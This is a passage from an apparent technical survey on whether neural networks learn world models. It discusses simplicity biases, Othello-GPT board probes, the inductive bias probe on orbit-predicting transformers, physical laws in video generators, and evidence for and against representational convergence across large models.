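$$K(P(X)) + K(P(Y \mid X)) \le K(P(Y)) + K(P(X \mid Y)),$$

up to a constant, where $K$ is Kolmogorov complexity. The rule does not help with the earlier Gaussian example, in which either the red block drags the blue one or the reverse. Both worlds use the same equation with the names exchanged, so their descriptions are equally long.

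The constant in the rule comes from the choice of programming language. Grünwald explains in *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* that for any two general-purpose languages, the lengths of the shortest programs for the same data differ by at most a constant that does not depend on the length of the data. The choice of language therefore hardly matters when the data are long enough.

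This reassurance does not extend to the choice between $z$ and $T(z)$. Both models assign the same probability to every observation, so $L(D \mid M)$ is the same for both, however much data there is. Only the $L(M)$ terms differ, and they differ by no more than about the length of a program for $T$ or its inverse. If one model takes 1,000 bits to describe and the other 1,020, switching to another language could easily reverse the order. Even the $100\pi$ spiral, which looks very complicated when plotted, takes only a line or two of code. Description length can strongly favour one model only when the difference is large, as with the random string.

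A trained network's architecture and optimiser set the language that matters for it. If they made all functions equally likely, we would have no reason to expect the network to learn anything useful. The original no-free-lunch theorems imply that no single learner does well on every possible problem. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, reply that real problems are far from typical. Almost no dataset drawn uniformly at random can be compressed much, but real datasets are highly compressible, and trained neural networks can be used to compress their labels. They also find that modern networks are biased towards functions of low complexity, and that convolutional networks, though designed for images, have biases that are useful even on unrelated tabular data.

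This explains why one kind of network can learn so many different tasks, but it does not determine which variables the network will use. If $T$ has a short description, the data compress almost equally well in terms of $z$ or $T(z)$.

### Evidence from trained networks

Many experiments have found some preference for simplicity in transformers. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) surveys work in which transformers favour low-sensitivity functions, whose output rarely changes when one input changes. It also cites a finding that transformers learn the shortest RASP program that fits the training data, where RASP is a small programming language for describing what transformers can compute. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) says that transformers typically learn interactions between a few variables before those between many,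 but that this bias is not yet fully explained.

Neural networks don't always prefer simple functions. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites a 2025 claim that networks have a built-in Occam's razor, with a strong bias towards low Kolmogorov complexity. But it also cites 2025 work in which researchers designed activation functions that produce a bias towards complexity. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* reports that the choice of activation function changes how strong the preference for simplicity is.

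Evidence that a learner prefers one kind of simplicity is not evidence that it prefers another. For example, the function that indicates whether at least one of ten blocks is in the left half has degree 10, the highest possible. But moving one block to the other half changes the function's value only if the other nine are all on the right, which happens in 1 of 512 random arrangements. A learner that prefers low sensitivity would therefore favor this function, whereas the learner in Zhang and colleagues' theorem, which prefers low degree, would treat it as maximally complex. Most of the evidence on transformers concerns sensitivity, so it does not show that they meet the theorem's condition.

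Deep networks tend to learn low-rank maps, which use few independent directions. A newer paper, *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (2025), connects this bias to world models more directly by studying how it interacts with how far ahead a model must predict. In a task with two independent environments, the model represented them in unrelated ways when the horizon was short. With a long horizon, the two representations collapsed into one shared structure that revealed the symmetry between the environments. This suggests that longer horizons might help partly by giving the bias more influence, as well as by making quantities such as velocity more useful. The analysis covers linear models and is not presented as a general account of predictive learning.

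The theorem establishes which representation is simplest for a fixed set of tasks, but not whether further training will extend it consistently. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, models pretrained on several tasks about the relations between cities reliably developed similar representations of the world. But when the models were fine-tuned to add new cities, some tasks, termed divergent, prevented the new cities from fitting into the existing representation and made the models generalise worse.

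A bias towards simple structure helps most when the environment has that structure. *Learning Computational Structure for Sample-Efficient Prediction* (2026) compares LeWi, a method that favours sparse interactions, in which each prediction depends on small groups of variables, with seven other methods on 17 simulated control and prediction tasks with limited data. LeWi won 99 of the 119 comparisons, tied 6 and lost 14. Its advantage was largest in simple control and navigation. Most of the ties and losses were on tasks with bodies that have many coupled joints and on manipulation tasks, where the robot's motion and the object's depend on each other. All the models received the state itself as input, so the results concern the transition rule, not the encoder.

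### When the simplest function is wrong

A preference for simplicity can also lead a learner to a shortcut, a function that fits the training data but fails elsewhere. Suppose the recordings never show both blocks on the right, and the task is to report $z_1 z_2$, whether they are in the same half. In the other three arrangements,

$$z_1 z_2 = z_1 + z_2 - 1 .$$

The right side has degree 1, so a learner that works directly from $z_1$ and $z_2$ and prefers low degree will choose it. When both blocks end up on the right, that expression returns $-3$ instead of 1.

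Networks made this kind of mistake in another ten-bit experiment by Zhang and colleagues. They were trained on the 56 of 1,024 possible states in which at most two of the ten latent bits were $-1$. One task was to compute the product $x_1 x_4 x_5$ of three observed bits, which equals $z_1 z_5$ because the other latent bits cancel. Networks given the observed bits fitted the 56 states but had large errors on the rest, while networks given the latent bits generalised to all the states. When the training data covered every state, networks given the observed bits also learned the correct function.

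For this kind of gap, the researchers prove that if the training states are those with at most $r$ latent bits equal to $-1$, those states determine any function of degree at most $r$ in the latent bits. A learner that already has the true variables and prefers low degree will then generalise correctly, while the simplest direct solution can be badly wrong. In the experiment, however, the researchers supplied the true variables. The networks that had to learn from incomplete data learned the shortcut, so the benefit depends on first learning the representation from broader data or more tasks.

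Noise in the inputs can favor simple functions too strongly. If each observed bit has a 10% chance of being flipped, the correlation between an observed bit and the true one is 0.8. For a product of five bits, the correlation between the observed and true products is $0.8^5$, or about 0.33. Errors in terms that multiply many bits therefore add less to the loss, and the best prediction from noisy inputs can differ from the function that produced the answers.

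*Trapped by simplicity* (2026) constructs a dataset of this kind, on which transformers can get stuck at a function simpler than the true one. In a different experiment, an extra penalty on complexity moved most of the transformers closer to the true function, which was a majority vote.

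## What do models learn when the true state of the world is known?

In a board game or a simulated solar system, researchers know the exact state at every step and can compare it with what a network has learned. The networks in these experiments are mostly small, but many train on the same objectives as large models.

### Reading and editing an Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each new disc flips any line of opposing discs trapped between it and another disc of the player's own colour. In 2023, Li and colleagues described Othello-GPT, a transformer that learned to predict the next move from earlier moves. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) notes that the network never received the rules or saw a board, yet predicted legal moves in new games with very high accuracy.

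Li and colleagues then trained probes to read each square from the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally. On games made of random legal moves, nonlinear probes classified squares as black, white or empty with 0.88 to 0.98 accuracy, while linear probes reached 0.76 to 0.79. Later in 2023, Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes work much better if the labels mark whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, instead of whether it is black or white. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) repeated the comparison on the published network, and linear probes scored 0.745 with black and white labels and 0.986 with own and opposing labels.

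The two labellings differ by a factor that depends on whose turn it is. Let $m$ be $+1$ for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and $-1$ for an opposing disc, and let $t$ be $+1$ if black moves next and $-1$ if white does. The disc is black when $m\,t = 1$, and a linear probe cannot multiply $m$ and $t$ if they are stored separately. The rule for legal moves is the same for both players when stated in terms of own and opposing discs, so a learner biased toward low-degree functions would plausibly use these variables too.

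A probe can also score well without the network tracking captures. Consider a baseline that labels each disc by who placed it, without accounting for flips. The published percentages imply that this baseline would score about 0.80 with black and white labels, which is higher than the linear probe's 0.745. With the relative labels, however, the linear probe closes 92% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score, which is good evidence that the network represents the board.

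A network may not use a variable that a probe can decode. In Tan and colleagues' robot experiments, for example, an untrained network preserved force readings that it had never learned to use. To test whether Othello-GPT uses its representation of the board, Li and colleagues edited its activations until the probe decoded a different board, and the predicted moves shifted towards those that were legal on the edited board. Nanda and colleagues did this by adding a single vector. These interventions are stronger evidence than the association between attention patterns and legal moves that Yehezkel Rohekar and colleagues found, because they change the board representation directly. But they show only that the network uses the board to predict moves, not that it would use the board for a new task.

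A network can predict the next move without tracking the whole board, since many discs don't affect which moves are legal now. Those discs may matter later, and in ordinary training the loss on later moves also shapes the computations at earlier ones. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) compared ordinary training with myopic training, which removes that influence. Probes recovered the board much less well from the myopic network. However, that network also trained less stably and predicted moves less accurately, which may explain part of the difference.

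### When concepts share dimensions

Linear probes can also fail if a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* that such a network can represent concepts linearly even though no linear probe can recover them.

Suppose three concepts have strengths $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$ between 0 and 1, at most two are active at once, and the network stores them in two numbers:

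$$y = (z_1 - z_3,\; z_2 - z_3).$$

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether $z_1$ is above 0.5. If the training texts contain concepts 1 and 2 together, or 2 and 3 together, but never 1 and 3, the first number in $y$ is $z_1$ in the first case and $-z_3$ in the second. The rule "the first number is above 0.5" is always right on these texts. But it fails on a new text with $z_1 = 0.9$ and $z_3 = 0.6$, which gives $y = (0.3, -0.6)$. The concept can still be recovered, because no other combination of at most two concepts produces these numbers, but this takes a nonlinear method that searches for a combination with few active concepts.

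Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that recovering a million concepts, with 100 active at once, takes about 920 dimensions if the recovery is nonlinear and about 20,000 if it is linear. A typical language model has about 4,096. Both estimates are rough because they leave out unknown constants in the underlying bounds.

Although sparse autoencoders are nonlinear, they had no consistent advantage over linear probes at any size in simulations that withheld certain combinations of concepts during training. Given the true dictionary (the list of directions that stand for the concepts), a search run separately for each input reached an accuracy of about 0.97 on the withheld combinations, for up to 10,000 concepts. With a dictionary learned from data by a classical method, the search scored 0.92, against 0.83 for a linear probe, as long as there were no more than 500 concepts. Running the same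 search on an autoencoder's dictionary hardly helped, because the dictionary's directions were wrong.

The differences were much smaller on activations from the language model Gemma-2-2B. Average accuracy over eight text-classification tasks was 95.8% for the search with a learned dictionary, 95.6% for linear probes and 94.6% for sparse autoencoders. But these tasks did not withhold any combinations, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public benchmark of natural text that does, so it is unclear how often probes on large language models fail in this way.

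### The inductive bias probe

Instead of decoding the state, one can watch how a model generalises when it learns something new. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, call their version of this test the inductive bias probe:

1. Choose a world model to test, meaning a rule $\phi$ that assigns a state $\phi(x)$ to each input $x$.
2. Generate many small datasets in which the correct output depends only on the state.
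3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the pretrained model on each dataset $D$, giving a prediction function $\hat m_D$.
4. Record each copy's predictions on inputs that were not in its dataset.
5. Compare how the predictions for different inputs vary together across the copies.

Suppose the world is a line of five positions, an agent starts at position 1, and R and L move it right and left. The sequences R and RRL both end at position 2. Position 2 might have the output 1 in one dataset and 0 in another. If a model generalises from the position, every copy of it will give the two sequences the same prediction, whether or not that prediction is correct.

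For yes-or-no outputs, there are two scores:

$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big),$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - P\big(\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\big).$$

R-IB measures whether inputs with the same state get the same prediction, and D-IB measures whether inputs with different states get different predictions. Vafa and colleagues rescale both so that 0 means no information and 1 is perfect. Both metrics are necessary because a model that always answers "yes" has a high R-IB but a low D-IB.

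For continuous outputs, one measures the average distance between the model's predictions for two inputs, then does the same for an oracle, a simple learner that receives the true state. If the model generalises from the state, the two distances should match for every pair of inputs.

### Recovering a force law from orbits

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, or 20 billion tokens. Each sequence listed the coordinates of a star and up to ten planets at regular intervals, with each coordinate sorted into one of 7,000 bins. The network predicted new orbits with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. Its mean squared error one step ahead was $1.9 \times 10^{-8}$, compared with $1.2 \times 10^{-4}$ for a baseline that repeats the previous position.

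They then fine-tuned copies of it on 100 datasets of 100 examples each, in which the output was a linear function of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The copies often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar states.

In a more direct test, the researchers fine-tuned the network to predict the gravitational force on the planets of our solar system, using the true force at 1% of the observations. Its predictions were poor. The researchers also fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force on a larger set of simulated systems, then used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits the data, to express its predictions in terms of the two masses and the distance $r$. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of predictions.

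| Source | Force is proportional to |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | $m_1 m_2 / r^2$ |
| Sample 1 | $\left(\sin\frac{1}{\sin(r - 0.24)} + 1.45\right) \cdot \frac{1}{1/r + m_2}$ |
| Sample 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\, m_1))$ |
| Sample 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48 / m_1))$ |
| Sample 4 | $\sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m_1)$ |
| Sample 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

An oracle that predicted each force from the two most similar known states led to Newton's law in all five samples.

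Vafa and colleagues interpret the formulas as a sign that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The table is good evidence that the network did not learn Newton's law, but weak evidence that it learned five other laws. The same fine-tuned network made all the predictions, and the samples differed only in which 1,000 points the symbolic regression received, so the variation also reflects how unstable the regression is when no short formula fits. The formula from sample 2, for example, does not depend on distance and its value never varies by more than a factor of two, whereas distance alone can change the true force almost 20,000-fold in these systems.

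The oracle also had the advantage of receiving the masses. A planet is so much lighter than its star that its mass can hardly be inferred from the orbit, yet the force is proportional to that mass. The researchers partly compensated by including two labelled points from each test orbit in the training data. They also repeated the experiment with two bodies of similar mass, whose masses can be inferred from their motion, and the regression again returned a wrong law, $m_1 e^{-r}$. The test on our solar system avoids the problem altogether because it rescales the forces within each orbit.

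### Positions on a line and Othello boards

The researchers next trained five kinds of network to predict moves on the line and in Othello. On the line of five positions, every network's top prediction was always legal. In Othello, it was legal at least 99% of the time, according to the paper's table. The table below gives scores from the inductive bias probe for three of the networks. The LSTM and Mamba-2 read a sequence one token at a time and update a running memory, while a transformer can look back at every earlier token. The networks labeled "untrained" had no pretraining and were trained only on the small datasets.

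| Network | Line: R-IB | Line: D-IB | Othello: R-IB | Othello: D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, untrained | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, pretrained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, pretrained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Mamba-2, untrained | 0.24 | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| Mamba-2, pretrained | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

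On the line, pretraining made all three networks more likely to treat sequences alike when they end at the same position. Scores fell as the number of positions increased. In Othello, pretraining did not raise the transformer's R-IB, and it lowered the D-IB of all three networks.

To explain these results, Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks use heuristics that group states by which moves are legal next and ignore other differences. On the line, for example, positions 2, 3 and 4 all allow the same moves. In Othello, the pretrained transformer's D-IB was 0.46 for different boards with the same legal moves, and 0.63 for boards with different legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to output the whole board, it often got discs wrong but still produced a board with the correct legal moves.

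The networks must store more than this. Positions 2 and 3 allow the same next move, but after one step left, only the agent that started at 3 can go left again. A network that never makes an illegal move must store that difference. The probe therefore tests whether fine-tuning uses the stored state, not whether the network stores it.

The grouping has another possible explanation. Boards with the same legal moves probably resemble each other in other ways, and positions 2, 3 and 4 are closer together on average than positions with different legal moves. A network that generalised smoothly from the true state would also give such boards more similar predictions.

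### Is fine-tuning a fair test?

A low D-IB has the same ambiguity in general. Each small dataset assigns outputs to states at random, so the output for one board doesn't help predict the output for a board that differs by a single disc. A network that stores the exact board but gives similar boards similar outputs, which is usually sensible, would score lower.

The scores also depend on the amount of fine-tuning data. For the pretrained Othello transformer, increasing the number of examples from 10 to 500 lowered R-IB from 0.86 to 0.58 and raised D-IB from 0.36 to 0.85. The number of fine-tuning steps mattered less.

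On less arbitrary tasks, pretraining helped. Vafa and colleagues trained networks to predict which colour had more discs on the board. The pretrained transformer was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the untrained one. Accuracy also rose from 85.5% to 96.5% on whether black had more discs in the top or bottom half, and from 96.7% to 99.6% on a question about the edges. Since these answers depend only on the board, the network must have learned something useful about the board during pretraining.

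The paper claims that networks with better scores on the probe transfer better to these three tasks, but it reports only the absolute values of the supporting correlations. When recalculated from the published tables, the correlations with accuracy match the reported sizes (0.48, 0.65 and 0.96) almost exactly, but all three are negative. The combined score, R-IB divided by $1 - \text{D-IB}$, is highest for an untrained network that transfers badly. That network's predictions for different boards are almost unrelated, which gives it a D-IB of 0.99. R-IB alone correlates positively with accuracy, at between about 0.5 and 0.8, but over only ten networks.

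The choice of fine-tuning task can matter as much as the pretrained model. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* added 100 invented cities to a network that already had an internal map of the real ones, fine-tuning on one task at a time. After fine-tuning on angles between cities, the network could use the new cities in all the other tasks to a significant degree, but after fine-tuning on distances, it could use them only for distances. Both versions started from the same network and map, so failure after fine-tuning does not show that a world model is absent, because the training method may not make use of it.

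### From Kepler to Newton

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Kepler to Newton* that the orbit transformer failed because of how its input was represented. Each of its 7,000 coordinate bins started with its own random vector, so neighbouring positions began as unrelated as distant ones. In the network that Vafa and colleagues published, a linear probe recovered the coordinates from the trained vectors with an $R^2$ of only 0.86.

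To study this, Liu and colleagues trained small transformers on points from sine waves, varying the number of bins $V$ and the number of training tokens $D$. The error of the linear map closely followed

$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\, D^{-1.15}\, V^{1.33}.$$

Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. Increasing the vectors beyond about eight dimensions did not help.

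They then made three changes to the training:

- **Smoothness.** The network receives and predicts coordinates as continuous numbers, so it does not have to learn which positions are close together.
- **Stability.** Small errors in continuous predictions build up until a planet falls into the sun or flies away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training teaches the network to correct such errors. With the best noise level, continuous prediction was more accurate than bins for every amount of data they tested.
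- **Temporal locality.** The network sees only the last two positions instead of up to 100.

After the first two changes, the network predicted orbits well but still did not represent forces precisely. When the network received 100 past positions as input, linear probes recovered the size and shape of the orbit's ellipse with an $R^2$ of about 0.998, and the force with about 0.9. When it received only two, the $R^2$ for the force rose to 0.999 and the $R^2$ for the ellipse fell to about 0.9. Liu and colleagues call the first a Keplerian world model and the second a Newtonian one, because Kepler described orbits as ellipses and Newton explained them by a force.

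Two positions favour the force because of how the next position depends on them. For a short time step $\Delta t$,

$$r_{t+1} \approx 2r_t - r_{t-1} + (\Delta t)^2 a_t, \qquad a_t = -GM\,\frac{r_t}{\|r_t\|^3}.$$

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, so the network only has to compute the acceleration $a_t$, which is the force per unit of mass. A network given a hundred positions can instead fit an ellipse to them. Fitting an ellipse also makes long forecasts more accurate because it averages out noise, so minimizing the prediction loss does not favor computing the force.

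This result depends on every orbit having the same value of $GM$, which represents the pull of the sun. The paper does not list this simplification among its limitations. Vafa and colleagues used stars of 0.5 to 5 solar masses. Two positions are enough to work out a planet's speed but not how strongly its star pulls on it, so at least three are necessary when the star's mass varies. Temporal locality would still be a reasonable bias in that case, but the right context length depends on which quantities are unknown.

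Liu and colleagues also tested their networks with linear probes, not the inductive bias probe. They showed that the networks compute the force, but not that the networks would apply it to a new task.

In a companion post, *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Ziming Liu (2026) replies to Vafa and colleagues that world models are not unique. People can predict where a ball will land without knowing Newton's equations, and several theories may fit equally well when the only task is to predict orbits. This is right for those orbits. If $GM$ is known, an invertible nonlinear map relates a planet's position and velocity to its ellipse, its place on the ellipse and its direction of travel, so no passive recording of such orbits could show which description is correct. The two descriptions stop being equivalent in other situations, such as three bodies of similar mass, where the force law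 still holds but the paths are no longer ellipses. Liu therefore recommends training on more varied tasks and restricting some parts of the network to the recent past while others keep the full context.

Adding physical information can also help, even with the same bins and next-token prediction. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained an orbit transformer to estimate each planet's angular momentum as an extra task. Its forecasts improved, although it did not use those estimates to generate orbits. A module based on the bodies' relative positions and motions also improved forecasts. For video of pendulums and springs, they replaced repeated prediction in the representation with learned equations of motion, and the error in a simple pendulum's angle over 400 steps fell from 0.88 to 0.22 radians. But both video models trained on the true positions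 and velocities as well as images. The researchers warn that estimating a physical quantity better does not automatically make long forecasts more reliable.

Some networks learn a standard method without such help. IAIFI, a physics and AI institute, describes a transformer trained on oscillators that internally computed a matrix exponential, which physicists usually use to calculate how such a system moves. The study used two correlational and two causal criteria, so its evidence is stronger than a successful probe alone would provide.

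### Physical laws in generated video

In 2024, Kang and colleagues trained diffusion models on simulated videos of moving and colliding shapes to test whether video generators learn physical laws. The models were accurate for speeds and sizes within the training range but failed outside it, even with larger models and more data. In new situations, they tended to imitate the most similar training example instead of following a general rule.

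Later benchmarks test generators trained on much broader video, whose contents nobody controls. *WorldModelBench* (2025) gives each video a point for each of five physical laws it follows, such as objects not floating or passing through each other. *PhysicsMind* (2026) measures more precisely whether positions, speeds and accelerations match those expected for balanced objects, levers and bodies free of outside forces.

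*Principia* (2026) includes comparisons between objects. For example, a solid cylinder should roll down a slope faster than a hollow one, whatever their masses. One generator showed this correctly, but its video of a collision wrongly showed two blocks moving the same distance. In other videos, blocks of different mass moved similar distances on springs, cylinders changed into other objects, and a third ball appeared from nowhere.

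Generators also have trouble when one physical law applies after another. In *Apple-π* (2026), they generally did worse on scenes that combined several laws than on scenes with one. If a ball falls and then hits another, for instance, its speed at the end of the fall has to determine the collision. They also did worse on real scenes than on simulated ones, although the same laws apply to both. This fits Zidan and colleagues' conclusion that generators capture regularities that correlate with physics without enforcing its laws.

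A correct video is harder to interpret than a wrong one. As *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) notes, an apple may fall because the prompt said it would, not because the model has learned about gravity. A better test would keep the prompt the same and change only the starting image, for example by altering an object's size or speed. Even a wrong video does not show whether the model misjudged the state, applied the wrong rule, or drew the right outcome badly.

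### From small worlds to large models

Although its world is small, the orbit transformer shows that nearly perfect prediction does not guarantee that a network, however large, will use the underlying law when it learns something new. The problem with bins could also affect any model that turns continuous quantities into separate tokens, though the effect should be smaller with more data per token.

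These examples don't establish how often such failures occur. The orbit transformer learned a single task, which can be done equally well with an ellipse or a force. A large language model learns from many kinds of text, including physics textbooks, so general laws are more useful for its predictions, and it can state Newton's law. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa describes the small worlds as a test bed for comparing models and training methods on problems with a known answer.

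Vafa and colleagues ran a small test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three language models that were current in mid-2025. Each model received 450 positions of a planet orbiting a sun at the origin, along with ten values of an unnamed outcome, which was the strength of the gravitational force, and had to predict the remaining values. In the published example, the outcome is $2.908 \times 10^{-5}$ at $(-26.06, -7.01)$ and $2.909 \times 10^{-5}$ at $(-26.04, -7.08)$. Multiplying each by the squared distance from the sun gives about 0.0212 both times, so a solver who thinks of an inverse-square law can predict every missing value without knowing the masses. Most of the models' predictions across five solar systems were poor.

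The law was certainly in the models' training text, but they did not reliably recognise that it applied. The test covered only five systems, used no fine-tuning and did not mention force in the prompt, so it provides little evidence about what their internal representations contain. It provides no evidence about models released since.

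## Does scale make different models converge on one world model?

Nobody knows the full state of the world behind the web's text and photographs, so researchers often compare large models with each other instead. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) argues that networks trained with different objectives on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, and that scale drives the convergence. The name refers to Plato's prisoners, who see only shadows on a cave wall. Images and texts correspond to the shadows, and large models are hypothesized to recover the reality that produces them.

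If this is right, a training objective may not need to specify the latent variables, because every sufficiently capable model would learn the same representation of them.

### Reasons to expect convergence

Huh and colleagues argue that fewer representations are good for a thousand tasks than for ten, and that next-token prediction and contrastive learning each amount to training on many tasks at once. They also argue that two small networks may be unable to express the best representation and so learn different approximations of it, while two large ones can both reach it. Finally, a larger network can fit the same data in more ways, but they suppose that it is also more strongly biased toward simple functions, which narrows the range of solutions it is likely to learn.

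The capacity argument assumes that there is one best representation, but many objectives allow a family of equally good ones. Which one a model learns therefore depends mostly on the training tasks and the preference for simplicity. Zhang and colleagues proved that these two together favour the variables in which the training tasks are simple, which may not be the variables that generate the data.

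### Counting shared neighbours

Two networks usually differ in their number of dimensions, and a text model cannot read images, so one cannot compare their representations number by number. Instead, one takes $n$ images with captions, gives the images to one network and the captions to the other, and checks whether both place the same items close together. Let $S_f(i)$ be the $k$ items nearest to item $i$ in the first representation and $S_g(i)$ the $k$ nearest in the second. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is

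$$m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S_f(i) \cap S_g(i)|}{k}.$$

If the networks agree on two of a photograph's ten nearest neighbours, that photograph scores 0.2. Two unrelated representations score $k/(n-1)$ on average for $k$ neighbours among $n$ items, which is about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024.

In the original experiment, Huh and colleagues compared language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families with several kinds of vision model on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. The better a language model predicted text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models. But the highest score was only 0.16, meaning the networks shared fewer than two neighbours in ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference. More detailed captions raised the score, which suggests that part of the mismatch comes from what captions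 leave out.

They also compared 78 vision models and found that models that did well on more tasks were more alike. Sixty of the 78 were contrastively trained ResNets, a type of convolutional network, and all but one of the others were vision transformers. The most capable group may therefore also have been the most uniform in design.

The score also depends on the size of the pool. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 images are about the nearest 1%, so two networks can agree on many of them by placing dogs closer to cats than to bridges. With a pool of a million images, the same score would require much finer agreement.

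### A world in which convergence is provable

Huh and colleagues prove convergence for an idealised world, which consists of a sequence of discrete events. Each kind of sensor turns every event into a distinct observation, without noise or loss. For a contrastive learner whose positive pairs are observations close together in time, the best representation satisfies

$$f(x_a)^\top f(x_b) = \log \frac{P(x_a, x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)} + c,$$

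where $P(x_a, x_b)$ is the probability that the two observations occur close together and $c$ is a constant. The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information (PMI). If two events each make up 10% of the record and form 0.5% of the nearby pairs, they occur together half as often as chance would predict, and their PMI is $\log 0.5 = -0.69$. Since every event has exactly one image and one description, the PMI is the same for pictures and for words. A vision model and a text model therefore learn the same inner products, apart from the constant.

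The equation requires a representation that can produce these inner products, and the condition that guarantees one is strict. Different events must never occur together more often than chance, which excludes pairs like rain and umbrellas. The ratios for different pairs must also be nearly equal. For 1,000 equally common events, each of which accounts for half of what happens near it, the ratios must differ by less than 1%. The guarantee therefore currently covers only worlds with almost no structure among different events. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Huh and colleagues expect that it can be relaxed.

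The paper acknowledges that its theorem does not cover sensors that lose information or add noise. A caption such as "two blocks on a table" fits many arrangements, so it violates the assumption that each event has its own description.

Even in the idealised world, the models converge on how often events occur together, not on the variables behind them. In the earlier example of states on a sphere, the PMI is proportional to $z^\top z^+$, so the learner recovers the state up to a rotation. With other transition rules, the PMI is a different function of the two states. The PMI also depends on behaviour, since a robot that always pushes left produces different frequencies from one that pushes at random. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models resemble each other but objects to the Platonic explanation. One of its objections is that a probability distribution over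 events is not a representation, so representations could not converge to it.

### Corrections for width and depth

Similarity scores can rise with model size even when the models are not similar. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) trace this to two causes in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*.

The first is width, and it mostly affects global measures such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities of all pairs of items and not only of neighbours. With more dimensions there are more chance correlations. For two unrelated sets of Gaussian noise with $d$ dimensions and $n$ samples, the expected CKA is roughly

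$$\frac{d/n}{1 + d/n},$$

or 0.50 for 1,024 dimensions and 0.89 for 8,192, with 1,024 samples. Nearest-neighbour scores hardly have this problem, because their chance level depends on $k$ and not on $d$.

The second cause is depth. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two networks with 12 layers each give 144 chances of a high score, and two with 48 layers give 2,304.

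Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling the captions so that they no longer belong to their images, then repeating the whole comparison, including the search over layers. If $\tau$ is the score that only 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceed, the corrected score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\; 0\right).$$

A raw score of 0.6 with $\tau = 0.5$ becomes 0.2.

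They repeated the original experiment on 204 pairs of vision and language models and measured how strongly each score correlated with the language models' performance ranking.

| Measure | What it compares | Correlation before correction | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | All pairwise similarities | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | Overall shape | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Which items are close | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

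The neighbour result therefore replicates, and it also appeared between language models and the larger of the video models they tested. But the agreement disappeared when they compared the distances between close items instead of which items were neighbours. They propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that models converge only on which items are near each other.

This is a smaller change to the original claim than it may seem, because Huh and colleagues had already found only a weak trend with CKA and chose to compare neighbours partly for that reason. But it matters for world models. Suppose one network places three items at distances 1, 2 and 3 from a fourth, and another places them at 1, 10 and 100. The networks agree on the order of the neighbours, but a planner that minimises distance would treat the two very differently.

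The case against global convergence is also unsettled. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show that correcting the maximum over layers can itself remove the trend in CKA, so they consider global convergence an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that CKA and neighbour overlap differ in more than whether they measure global or local similarity. CKA compares amounts of similarity, while neighbour overlap compares only relations. Different results from the two measures therefore do not by themselves show that models agree locally and disagree globally.

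### Agreement without accuracy

Suppose all the videos of the table come from one laboratory, where a yellow lamp is on whenever the red block is in the left half. The lamp is easier to see than the block. This shared dataset alone could lead two networks with different architectures and losses to learn the lamp's colour, place the same images close together and score near 1 for agreement. But neither network could locate the block once someone moved it without switching the lamp.

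A shared architecture can do the same. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that untrained networks had a higher average CKA (0.864) than trained ones (0.612). An untrained transformer still passes on information about which words are in its input, so two of them can respond alike to similar texts before either has learned anything. Among the trained models, agreement was mostly in the layers that process the input, and it was strongest on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed.

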